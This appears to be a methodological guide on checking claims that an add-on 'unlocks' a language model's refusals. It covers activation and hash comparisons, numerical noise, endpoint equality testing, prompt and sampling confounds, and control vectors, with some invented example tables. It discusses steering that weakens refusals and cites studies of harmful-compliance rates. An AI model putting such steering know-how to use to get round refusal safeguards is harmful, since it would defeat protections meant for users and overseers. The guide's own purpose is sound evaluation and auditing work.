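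A self-report counts as evidence only if it depends on the internal state it describes, so that changing the state would change the report. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) calls this requirement grounding. *Latent Introspection* (2026) uses a design that can test for it. The researchers fixed the first turn of a conversation, injected a concept while the model processed that turn, and removed the injection before asking the model about it. The transcript was the same with and without the injection, so any above-chance accuracy had to come from the model's hidden states.

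The same idea gives a way to weigh the announcement "I am unlocked". Call the announcement $R$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{on}\mid R)}{P(\text{off}\mid R)}=\frac{P(R\mid\text{on})}{P(R\mid\text{off})}\times\frac{P(\text{on})}{P(\text{off})}$$

Suppose a tester keeps the text identical, and the model makes the announcement in 95 of 100 runs with the add-on enabled and 94 of 100 with it disabled. The first fraction on the right is then about 1.01, so the announcement barely changes the odds. A claimant who has never asked the question with the add-on disabled doesn't know this fraction, however confident the model's wording is.

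### Comparing the model with the add-on off and on

Someone with the weights and code can look for the change directly by running the model with and without the add-on, keeping everything else constant, and finding the earliest point where the two runs differ.

The tester first computes a hash of every weight file, which is a short string that a standard program derives from the file's contents. Changing even one stored number changes the hash. Matching hashes show that the files are the same, but the tester also has to list everything the program loads, because an adapter is normally stored in a separate file. The program might also alter the weights after loading them, so a careful tester hashes the copy in memory as well. A mismatch doesn't prove that the weights changed, because saving the same weights in another format also changes the hash.

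Next, the tester records the input as the token numbers that enter the model, after the software has added any system prompt and formatting. Comparing only what the user typed would miss any text a wrapper added later.

The reply also has to be the same in both runs. If the model writes freely, the two runs may choose different words, and from then on the activations would differ because the text differs, even if the add-on had stopped working. The tester therefore uses a forced continuation, feeding the model one fixed reply token by token in both runs, whatever the model would have chosen. Testing both the reply from the "off" run and the reply from the "on" run helps catch an add-on that acts only after certain words.

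During both runs, the tester records the activations at every layer and the logits before any decoding software alters them. Each kind of add-on leaves a different pattern in these recordings.

| Add-on | Weight hashes | Input token numbers | Activations | Raw logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text wrapper | Same | Different | Different from the start | Different |
| Decoding module | Same | Same | Same | Same |
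| Activation hook at layer 20 | Same | Same | Same through layer 19, different from layer 20 on | Usually different |
| Adapter in a separate file | Same for the original files, plus an extra file | Same | Different from the first adapted layer on | Usually different |
| Edited weights | Different | Same | Different from the first edited part on | Usually different |

A text wrapper that only rewrites the finished reply is an exception to the first row. It leaves the model's input and computation unchanged, so the only difference is between the tokens the model produced and the words on the screen. If a wrapper did change the input, the tester can feed the altered token numbers to the bare model. If the activations match those from the "on" run, the altered input accounts for the whole change inside the model.

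The pattern can also correct a misleading description. DoLa, the method whose results Da Silva and colleagues tried to replicate, is a decoding module because it leaves the activations and raw logits unchanged. A seller could still truthfully advertise it as working with the model's internals, because it reads an earlier layer.

If the add-on is a hook, subtracting the activation recorded with the hook off from the one recorded with it on gives what the hook added. In the earlier three-number example, the activation was $(1,0,2)$ with the hook off and $(4,0,2)$ with it on. The difference is $(3,0,0)$, which is the advertised vector $(1,0,0)$ at strength 3. If the difference at layer 20 doesn't match the advertised vector, the hook isn't doing what its documentation describes. If the hook acts only on reply tokens, the prompt's activations should be the same at every layer with the hook on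 or off.

Some add-ons combine several methods. If an add-on changes both the token IDs and a middle layer, the tester can switch off one part at a time, or feed the altered tokens to the model without the add-on, to see how much of the difference remains.

Learned input vectors are a borderline case. Someone with access to the code can train a few new vectors and insert them among the token embeddings that enter the first layer. The weight files and the token IDs for the visible text stay the same, but the activations differ from the first layer onward. The tester can find the extra vectors by comparing everything that enters the first layer with the model's embedding table.

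Such vectors work like a prompt, since the layers process them like any other input. But nobody could type them into a chat page, because they don't have to correspond to words. Whether this counts as a change "from inside" depends on the definition. It seems more informative to describe it as a change to the input that requires access to the running program.

The comparison is reliable only if the code that makes it is. A claimant can fake a recording as easily as a screenshot, so the tester should run the model independently. Even a genuine recording shows only where the change entered, not whether the named mechanism produced the new reply.

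### Measuring numerical noise first

Two runs with no add-on at all can produce slightly different activations. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from an AI company, gives an extreme example:

$$(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}=0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})=0.1$$

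In the first sum, the computer rounds away 0.1 because it is tiny compared with $10^{20}$. A model performs a huge number of additions, and the software may order them differently depending on the batch size (the number of requests it processes together).

The tester should therefore run the model with the add-on off twice and measure the difference before running it with the add-on on. A convenient measure for layer $\ell$ is the length of the difference relative to the original activation:

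$$d_\ell=\frac{\lVert h_b^{(\ell)}-h_a^{(\ell)}\rVert}{\lVert h_a^{(\ell)}\rVert}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two runs. A value of 0.01 means that the vector moved by 1% of its length.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured this noise in three open-weight models. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing only the batch size moved the activation vectors at the end of the prompt by a median of 0.5% to 1.3%, depending on the model. With 32-bit numbers, at least 99.9% of these vectors were identical to the last bit in two of the models, while the third showed differences of about 0.00005%. The deeper layers were only about 1.6 times as noisy as layer 3, and the noise had no systematic direction.

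A hook usually looks different from this. These invented figures show what a tester might find in a 32-layer model with a hook at layer 20.

| Activations leaving | Off compared with off | Off compared with on |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Layer 19 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Layer 20 | 0.011 | 0.350 |
| Layer 32 | 0.013 | 0.280 |

The jump at layer 20 is far above the noise, and the earlier layers show no jump. A hook that moved the activations by only 0.5% could go unnoticed in a single comparison. Switching to 32-bit numbers would help. Averaging the differences over many prompts would also help, because noise with no consistent direction tends to cancel while a fixed vector remains.

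The two "off" runs should differ in their settings as much as the "off" and "on" runs will. Thinking Machines points out that a model's computation normally repeats exactly if nothing about the batch changes, so two "off" runs at the same batch size may show no noise. If the "on" run then uses another batch size or graphics chip, the tester may mistake ordinary rounding differences for an effect of the add-on. The simplest solution is to use the same hardware, batch size and number format for every run.

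Khatri's results also show why the forced continuation matters. He trained simple classifiers on the activations and checked how often their outputs changed between two runs. Between 0.12% and 0.15% of outputs changed when the runs had produced the same tokens, compared with 12.9% when the tokens had diverged, so most of the apparent internal difference came from the text.

### Whether a hosted service runs the named model

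Outsiders cannot compare hashes or layers on a hosted service, and they rely on the provider to say which model is running. If DeepLatch's website lets visitors try a well-known model with the product on and off, the two settings may run different models.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a check that needs only text. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, with the same sampling settings, and compares the two collections of replies. For any two replies to the same prompt, let $k$ be the number of positions at which they have the same token. The distance between collections $A$ and $B$ is

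$$D=\bar{k}_{AA}+\bar{k}_{BB}-2\bar{k}_{AB}$$

where each $\bar{k}$ is an average over pairs of replies. If replies match at 6 positions on average within each collection and also at 6 between them, $D=6+6-12=0$. If they match at only 4 between the collections, $D=6+6-8=4$. To find out whether a distance could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the replies between the collections many times and counts how often the shuffled versions are as far apart.

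With an average of ten samples for each of 25 prompts, the test detected altered versions of a model with a median power of 77.4%, or about three times in four. It could also detect further training on code by comparing continuations of Wikipedia articles, so fine-tuning a model for one purpose may leave traces in its other output. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

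Later audits found similar problems among resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 endpoints from three services that sell access to well-known models without documenting how they obtain it. It used fingerprinting, which compares an endpoint's replies to a set of questions with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed, and three more deviated substantially from the official version. In one safety test, Google's official Gemini-2.5-flash endpoint scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while the resold versions scored about 0.67. In another, a resold GPT-5-mini scored twice as high as the official one, though both scores were very low. A tester who ran an add-on through a reseller and compared the results with an official baseline could mistake either difference for the add-on's effect.

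A failed equality test does not prove that a provider is dishonest. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest providers choose different temperatures, default system prompts and software, usually without documenting them. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tries to distinguish such adjustments from the substitution of another model. Its audit flagged a different model 78% of the time and a small change of temperature only 8%. But it also flagged the same model 61% of the time when the reasoning effort was raised from minimum to high.

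Passing these tests does not guarantee that a service is using the genuine model either. Zhang and colleagues tested services they set up themselves and found that fingerprinting missed 5% of substitutions and equality testing missed 18.67%. In Cai and colleagues' simulations, equality testing did no better than chance when only a fifth of the replies came from a compressed version of the model. A service could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

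For an add-on, these methods are most useful for checking the "off" setting, which should match the unmodified model. The "on" setting should differ if the product works, so a tester cannot use a difference there to tell a hook from a substitute model. If the fingerprint matches some other model, that is a strong reason to suspect a substitute, though not proof.

Providers can enable stronger checks. *DiFR* (2025) explains that if the provider and the tester share the random seed that drives sampling, the output becomes nearly deterministic and leaves much less room for undetected changes. Cai and colleagues favour trusted hardware, which can certify what code and weights a server is running. The hardware would need to certify the hook's code too, and the seller would have to cooperate.

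### Why identical requests can give different replies at temperature zero

On most hosted services, an unmodified model can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the token with the highest score. The number of other customers using the service affects the batch size, which affects the rounding, and a tiny difference in rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. A changed reply is therefore not enough to show that the add-on had an effect.

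Thinking Machines sent one question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the software did additions in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

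In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded a similar split. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The team also varied the type and number of graphics chips and the batch size. Across twelve set-ups at temperature zero, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero with 32-bit numbers. The other three models varied less, by about 2 to 5 points. Cai and colleagues compared hosted and local copies of two models on 100 questions at temperature zero, and none of the outputs matched exactly.

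If a refusal becomes an answer in a single pair of temperature-zero replies, the cause could therefore be server load, particularly if the model was nearly undecided about how to begin. But noise is a poor explanation for a large, consistent change. In Khatri's bfloat16 runs, a different batch size changed the first token of only 2.1% of replies, although a quarter had diverged by token 20. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical noise significantly affects token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but has a negligible effect on those near 0 or 1. If an unmodified model begins a refusal with 99% probability on each of 100 requests, rounding will not turn most of those refusals into answers.

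## Separating the add-on's effect from the prompt and the sampling settings

People who install an add-on often change other things at the same time. They may replace the system prompt, raise the temperature or resend each request until the model answers it. If the model then refuses less often, the add-on or any of these other changes could be responsible, so a simple before-and-after comparison is confounded. This can happen even with a genuine activation hook. Recordings of the activations may prove that the hook works as described, while the system prompt that came with it causes nearly all of the change in the replies.

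### What else may change along with the add-on

Seven changes are common enough to check for every time.

| Change | How it can affect refusals | Record that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | New standing instructions can change the model's role, tone or rules for the whole conversation | The complete text that enters the model, with the add-on off and on |
| Chat template | The model learned to refuse in one layout and may do so less reliably in another | The token numbers, including the markers between turns |
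| Conversation history | Earlier turns act as examples, and the model tends to continue in the same way | The token numbers from the first turn onward |
| Opening words for the answer | The model continues a reply that has already begun, so it may never reach the point of refusing | The token numbers up to where the model starts to write |
| Temperature and other sampling settings | The software picks less likely openings more or less often | The settings and random seeds of each run |
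| Length limit | A short limit can cut off a refusal or warning that comes late in the reply | The limit, and the reason each reply ended |
| Number of attempts | Every extra attempt is another chance of an answer | A log of all attempts, including discarded ones |

A chat template is the fixed layout software uses to present a conversation to a model, with special markers showing where each speaker's turn begins. Someone who loads an open-weight model with the wrong template can accidentally change its behaviour. If the mistake affects only the run with the add-on enabled, the change will look like an effect of the add-on.

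The opening words of a reply can strongly affect the rest of it. If a cooking app starts every reply with "A good leek soup", the model will almost certainly continue writing about leeks, even though nobody has changed its weights or attached a hook.

Conversation history can change a model's behaviour abruptly. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave models a series of questions and answers in the style of a persona, then asked a new yes-or-no question. As they added examples, the probability of an answer in character rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. A demonstration at the end of a long chat may therefore come after this rapid rise, which a fresh chat would not be close to reaching.

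A length limit on replies can mislead whoever scores them. Suppose a model describes a wild mushroom for two paragraphs and then declines to say whether it is safe to eat. With a limit of 100 tokens, the scorer sees only the description and may count it as an answer.

The system prompt, template, history and opening words all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, so the tester can record them together by saving the token IDs at the moment the model starts to write. For the sampling settings, length limit and number of attempts, the tester needs a log from the software. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) provides a good example of such a record. It lists the software versions, graphics chip, batch size, temperatures, seeds and maximum reply length, and states that the tests used no system prompt and each model's default template.

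### How refusals vary with seed and temperature

Software generates its random draws from a number called a seed, so a new seed normally produces different draws. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or an answer. Without any add-on, 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model, got replies with different labels.

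Part of this variation came from changing the temperature. When only the seed changed, an average of 7.8% of requests received more than one label at temperature zero, and 19.4% did at temperature one. The variation at temperature zero came partly from rounding differences and partly from the judge, which sometimes gave different labels to identical replies.

Higher temperatures did not make the models more compliant on average. The share of full answers was lowest at temperature one, at 3.0%, possibly because the replies were less coherent. A higher temperature can still make a misleading demonstration easier to produce, because more variable replies give someone selecting screenshots more to choose from.

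The scoring also affected how much the labels varied. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of requests with more than one label fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Counting them as answers gave 17.8%. Labels were less consistent for requests that a model answered more often, and least consistent for requests for copyrighted text. A claimant who demonstrates an add-on on borderline requests is therefore using those on which unmodified models' responses vary most. The study tested no models above 12 billion parameters, so larger models' responses may vary less.

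Larsen also checked how often a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B had the same label as the majority of five replies. The labels matched for 98.7% of requests at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature one. One reply per request is therefore a fair guide to this model's average behaviour across hundreds of requests, but not to its behaviour on a particular request.

### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

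Suppose an unmodified model answers a certain request with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The model refuses once with probability $1-p$, and it refuses $k$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^k$. The probability of at least one answer is everything that remains:

$$P(\text{at least one answer in } k \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model answers a prompt with probability $p=2\%$ on each of $k=50$ independent attempts, the probability of 50 refusals is $0.98^{50}\approx 0.36$, so the chance of at least one answer is about 64%. A claimant who makes 50 attempts with the add-on enabled and one with it disabled could therefore report a rise from 2% to 64% even if the add-on does nothing.

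Both arms of the test need the same number of attempts, $k$, but the gap between them still depends on $k$. If an add-on raises the single-attempt success rate, $p$, from 2% to 4%, the gap is 2 points at one attempt. At 50 attempts the rates are 64% and 87%, a gap of 23 points. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the second will think the add-on is much stronger than it is, so claimants should always report the single-attempt rate as well.

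The formula applies to one request, and applying it to an average over many requests usually overestimates the result. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the general rule of calculating the probability for each problem separately and then averaging. Suppose that, out of 100 requests, a model never answers 90 and has a 20% chance of answering each of the other ten on any attempt. The average is still 2%, but after 50 attempts at each, the model will have answered only about 10% of the requests, and further attempts will add almost nothing.

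Real sets of requests often contain many that a model hardly ever answers. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found this pattern in small models' results on mathematics problems and in leading systems' results on 159 harmful test requests, though one Llama model was an exception. When the pattern holds, the share of requests with no success after $k$ attempts falls roughly as $k^{-\alpha}$, as *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains. If $\alpha=0.5$, halving that share takes four times as many attempts. A tester therefore can't use the "off" arm's average to calculate its results over $k$ attempts, and has to run it $k$ times.

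If the log contains all the attempts, the tester can also work out the result for a smaller $k$. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an unbiased estimate for a request with $C$ successes in $N$ attempts:

$$1-\binom{N-C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain no success. With one success in 50 attempts and $k=10$, the fraction is 40/50, so the estimate is $1 - 40/50$, or 20%.

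"At least one success" is also the wrong measure for a claim of reliability, such as a seller's claim that a product "works every time". *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) contrasts it with the probability that all $k$ attempts succeed. If an add-on works half the time, five attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success and a 3% chance of five.

All these calculations assume the request stays the same. If the claimant rewords it after each refusal, every attempt tests a new prompt, and the "off" arm should get the same rewordings.

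### A two-by-two test of prompt and module

Suppose the maker of the cooking app trains its model to refuse requests for meat recipes, a harmless stand-in for safety behaviour. DeepLatch, the invented product from earlier, now comes as a package for open-weight models, with a new system prompt and a module that adds a vector to the activations. DeepLatch's maker reports that the compliance rate, the share of these requests to which the model gives a substantive answer, rises from 4% to 58%.

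That comparison changes the prompt and the module together. To separate their effects, a tester runs all four combinations of prompt and module, with 200 requests in each. These results are invented.

| | Module off | Module on | Module adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 4% (8 of 200) | 9% (18 of 200) | 5 points |
| DeepLatch's prompt | 52% (104 of 200) | 58% (116 of 200) | 6 points |
| Prompt adds | 48 points | 49 points | |

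The advertised gain of 54 points is the difference between the top left and bottom right cells. The module accounts for only 5 or 6 of those points. The prompt accounts for the rest, and using it with the unmodified model would produce most of the effect.

Even the 5 points are uncertain, because another 200 requests would give slightly different counts. The usual 95% confidence interval for a difference between two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each from $n$ requests, is

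$$(p_2-p_1)\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For 4% against 9%, the standard error is about 0.0245, so the interval is 5 ± 4.8 points. The module alone may therefore add almost nothing or as much as 10 points. For 52% against 58%, the interval is wider, from about −4 to 16 points, because rates near 50% vary more from sample to sample. The effect of the prompt alone is much clearer, with an interval of 41 to 55 points.

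The four cells should differ only in the prompt and the module, so the tester uses the same requests, template, temperature, length limit and number of attempts in all of them. The best way to run the "off" cells is to leave the module's software running with the vector's strength at zero, as in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, so that any change the software makes to the settings applies to every cell.

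Testing the module and all seven other changes in every combination would take $2^8=256$ cells. The tester can instead group all the text changes into a single "prompt" change and hold the sampling settings constant. If the text matters, the tester can run a later test to find out which part was responsible.

Somebody who has the prompt but not the module can still fill in the two "module off" cells, which in this example would be enough to show that the claim is exaggerated. If the prompt is an essential part of the product, as a seller may argue, then the product works largely as a text wrapper, and the seller should say so in the advertisement.

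*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) reports results for all four cells of a two-by-two table. The behaviour tested was following formatting instructions, such as dividing a reply into sections, and a script checked the replies. The figures are for Gemma-2-9B with an earlier team's steering method.

| | No steering | Steering | Steering adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction in the prompt | 11.4% | 30.8% | 19.4 points |
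| Instruction in the prompt | 85.7% | 88.7% | 3.0 points |

Here the internal intervention worked alone but added little once the prompt asked for the same thing. Someone who compared only the first cell with the last would credit steering with 77 points, while someone who tested it only alongside the instruction would conclude that it barely works. A small effect alongside a strong prompt therefore doesn't prove that a module is fake, so the test needs the "module only" cell.

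### Whether prompts and steering act through the same mechanism

Bigelow and colleagues argue that prompts and steering both change how strongly a model "believes" that a certain concept, such as a persona, applies to the conversation. They express this with Bayes' rule. For a concept $c$, its absence $c'$ and a text $x$,

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)}=\log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')}+\log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}$$

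Steering changes the first term on the right, the language model's starting belief, and examples in the text change the second, the evidence. Since the two terms add, each intervention should multiply the odds of the behaviour by a factor that doesn't depend on the other. The team fitted this additive model to Llama-3.1-8B's answers in five sets of persona questions. Its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the language model's probabilities.

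If this account is right, a module's gain in percentage points depends heavily on the prompt used with it. Going from 4% to 9%, a gain of 5 points, multiplies the odds by about 2.4. Starting from 52%, the same increase in odds gives 72%, a gain of 20 points. A claimant could therefore make a weak module look strong by pairing it with a prompt that brings the model close to its turning point.

The rule may not always hold. In Heyman and Vandeputte's table, steering multiplied the odds by about 3.5 without the instruction but only 1.3 with it. Those figures are averages over several types of instruction, and averages need not follow the rule even if each type does. It is safest to report all four cells so that readers can calculate whichever comparison they need.

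Heyman and Vandeputte directly measured what a steering prompt contributes at each token. They took a reply that a model had written under the prompt, ran it through the model with and without that prompt, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The contribution was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. In one test on flattery, the ordinary single-layer methods left the activations at the steered layer further from the prompted ones than no steering did, though later layers partly corrected this.

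They then trained a steering method to copy the prompt's contributions, varying the steering strength for each token. In the same test, from layer 10 onward, this method produced activations closer to the prompted ones than a paraphrase of the prompt did. So an internal intervention can imitate a prompt very closely, although the usual kind doesn't.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that, with probability one, no prompt produces exactly the same activations as steering. The proof uses a theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts give different internal states. A model accepts only a finite number of prompts up to its maximum length, so text can produce only separate points in a continuous space of states, and adding a steering vector almost certainly gives a state that is not one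 of them. Even if someone designs a vector to match a prompt's activation at one token, the two runs diverge at the next. The researchers also searched for matching prompts in three open-weight models and found none.

Mishra and colleagues conclude that success with steering doesn't show that a user could get the same result with text, and that safety tests should examine the two separately. This is sound advice, but their proof concerns exactly equal states, which even two prompts that differ by a comma don't produce. The proof doesn't settle whether some prompt would have the same effect on the replies, so it is compatible with Bigelow and colleagues' account, in which text and steering influence the same belief without producing identical vectors.

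### Why the prompt needs as much tuning as the module

For the two-by-two test, the tester should use the prompt that came with the add-on, because the aim is to explain the original demonstration. If the claimant also says that internal access achieves something text can't, the add-on has to beat the best prompt a tester can reasonably find.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made the best-known comparison of this kind. They tried to get two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into replies to ordinary instructions. They tested two layers in each model, with 500 concepts per layer. A judge model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

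$$S=\frac{3}{1/s_{\text{concept}}+1/s_{\text{instruction}}+1/s_{\text{fluency}}}$$

A reply with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. A vector so strong that it produces gibberish containing the concept therefore scores zero. These were the average scores out of 2.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a trained change to the activations | 0.741 |
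| LoRA adapter | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering vector | 0.543 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

Prompting had the highest average, although LoReFT scored slightly higher at one of the four layers (0.701 against 0.698). The tuning did not favour prompting. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for the steering methods and chose the best on separate instructions, whereas another language model wrote a prompt for each concept and nobody tuned it. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports a score of 1.079 for its own prompts, made by the same procedure for Gemma-2-9B, which is almost the same as the 1.075 in AxBench for layer 20 of that model.

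In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen partly defended sparse autoencoders in *Steering LLMs?*. They suspected that the features had scored badly because their labels were poor. AxBench had taken its concepts from labels that language models had written for the features. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for features active on posts with a certain tag, kept the 50 best matches that passed their other filters, and tuned the steering strength for each separately.

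Steering Gemma-2-9B with these features came close to AxBench's score for the LoRA adapter and matched it at several sites. A test of 100 random features with their old labels gave results much like the original ones. This suggests that poor labels and poor feature choice had held the method back.

Prompting still did better, and its scores also rose with the new concepts, perhaps because a tag such as "baseball" is easier to understand than many of the old labels. Easier concepts may explain part of the improvement, but they can't explain all of it, because on the concept score alone the gap between steering and prompting nearly closed. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model and expect prompting to remain hard to match in practice.

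Another method from the same month, by Heyman and Vandeputte, outperformed AxBench's prompts, so prompting no longer beats every internal method on this benchmark. The method's best version, which acts at every layer, scored 0.871 on Gemma-2-2B against 0.731 for prompting, and 1.120 on Gemma-2-9B against 1.075. But the method used 72 training examples per concept, while the prompting scores were the original ones, from untuned prompts. On the smaller model, the gain also came with a noticeable loss of relevance to the instruction.

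A vector can appear to beat prompting only because the tester tuned it more, as in this invented example. A tester tries 20 strengths of a formality vector, and the best scores 70 on new questions. The single prompt "Be formal" scores 60, so the vector appears to win. The tester then writes 20 prompts, some with examples of formal replies, and the best scores 80. The results no longer support the claim that the vector outperforms prompting.

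In a fair comparison, the tester tries equal numbers of candidate prompts and modules, develops both from the same examples, and picks the best of each using the same practice questions. The tester then scores the two winners once on questions not used earlier. Searching for the best prompt to change real safety behaviour would amount to searching for ways around refusals, so this part of the test should use a harmless behaviour, such as formality or refusing to give meat recipes.

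## Control interventions that show whether the named cause produced the effect

Suppose a larger test confirms that the DeepLatch module has a real effect. The model learned to refuse requests for meat recipes, but with the prompt unchanged, the module's vector increases the share it answers by 5 percentage points. DeepLatch's maker calls this the "open-mindedness" vector and says the model refuses less because it has become more open-minded.

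Steering in a random direction with the same strength might weaken refusals just as much. *The Rogue Scalpel*, an ICLR 2026 paper, reports that random steering can raise the harmful compliance rate from 0% to between 1% and 13%.

A tester runs control interventions to check whether the label is right. These replace the claimed vector with another one and keep the layer, token positions, prompts, settings and scoring the same.

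### Six controls and what each rules out

The table uses the formality vector from earlier, which in this invented example makes 60% of a cooking app's replies formal. For controls that use random draws, the table gives the range over 20 draws.

| Control | Formal replies | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No vector (strength zero) | 30% | The hook's software or settings caused the change |
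| Random vectors of equal length | 27–34% | Any push of this length has the effect |
| Random vectors with an equal effect on unrelated text | 22–43% | Any push that disturbs the model this much has the effect |
| Vectors rebuilt with shuffled labels | 9–58% | The examples and the method produce the effect without the labels |
| Vector for an unrelated concept | 35% | Any meaningful vector has the effect |
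| Reversed vector | 12% | The effect doesn't depend on which way the vector points |

The most common control is to substitute random vectors of the same length as the one being tested. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) used it for a vector meant to make Gemma-2-9B-IT explain things with analogies. That vector raised the overall score from about 3.22 to 3.94, while the random vectors left it at 3.22.

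Random vectors aren't always harmless. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the target measure by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two strengths. At the higher strength, the intended vector did 34 points better than the random one but only about 26 points better than no vector. The test used a single random direction, and another might have had a different effect, so a tester should try many random directions and report the spread of results.

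**Random vectors with an equal effect on unrelated text.** Two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts, because later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. A fairer control matches the disturbance. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities without the vector, $p$, and with it, $q$:

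$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence between two sets of probabilities is zero when they are the same. If a vector changes the probability of "leek" from 73% to 50% and that of "tomato" from 27% to 50%, the divergence is $0.73\ln(0.73/0.5)+0.27\ln(0.27/0.5)\approx 0.11$. The tester measures the divergence on texts unrelated to the target behaviour, then adjusts each random vector's strength until its average divergence matches that of the claimed vector.

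**Shuffled labels.** The tester flips a coin for each of the pairs of formal and casual examples. On heads the subtraction stays as it was, and on tails it is reversed, so the casual text counts as the formal one. Averaging these differences gives a vector from the same texts, model and method, but without the consistent labels meant to make it a formality vector.

One control is to add a vector for an unrelated concept, because a vector built from real examples may affect a model more than a random one does, whatever it represents. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, the intended task vector had an effect of 0.82 on a normalised scale in the Llama model tested, while four comparison vectors of equal length had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In the Qwen model, the intended vector scored 0.54, but three vectors built for other tasks scored between 0.61 and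 0.67. A random vector scored only 0.18, so the random control alone would have made the intended vector look specific.

Concepts that sound unrelated may also overlap inside the model. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found that vectors for other traits changed how models handled harmful requests. The change generally correlated with each vector's overlap with the direction associated with refusal.

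**Reversing the vector** should reverse its effect. For example, subtracting a formality vector should make replies less formal. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, subtracting the analogy vector lowered the analogy score from 3.22 to 2.41 on prompts that naturally call for analogies. This control also reveals the inverted vectors that Torop and colleagues found, which detect a concept but suppress it when added.

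Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, found that a vector meant to control hallucination, a model's habit of making things up, failed this check in free text. On a judge model's scale from 0 to 4, the replies averaged 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with it, whether Raj added or subtracted the vector. A vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, passed. Its scores were 1.35 with the vector subtracted, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with the vector added.

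A vector that passes the reversal check may still have the wrong label. If the formal examples were also longer, reversing the vector would make replies both shorter and less formal.

### SteerCheck's test of an anti-sycophancy vector

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, applied several of these controls to one vector and set the pass marks before seeing the results. The vector was meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. Adding it at layer 28 shifted the logits towards the non-sycophantic answer by an average of 4.23 across 128 two-choice questions.

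The control experiment used 960 comparison vectors, 320 from each of three families. The first family was fully random, the second was random within the eight directions along which the model's activations vary most, and the third was sign-randomised (the shuffled-label control). Every vector produced a KL divergence between 0.09 and 0.11 on neutral prompts, measured over 16 tokens.

| Family (320 vectors each) | 95th percentile of the effect | Vectors that matched or beat the steering vector | Vectors with a cosine of at least 0.5 with it |
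|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random within the main directions | 3.84 | 0 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 | 25.3% |

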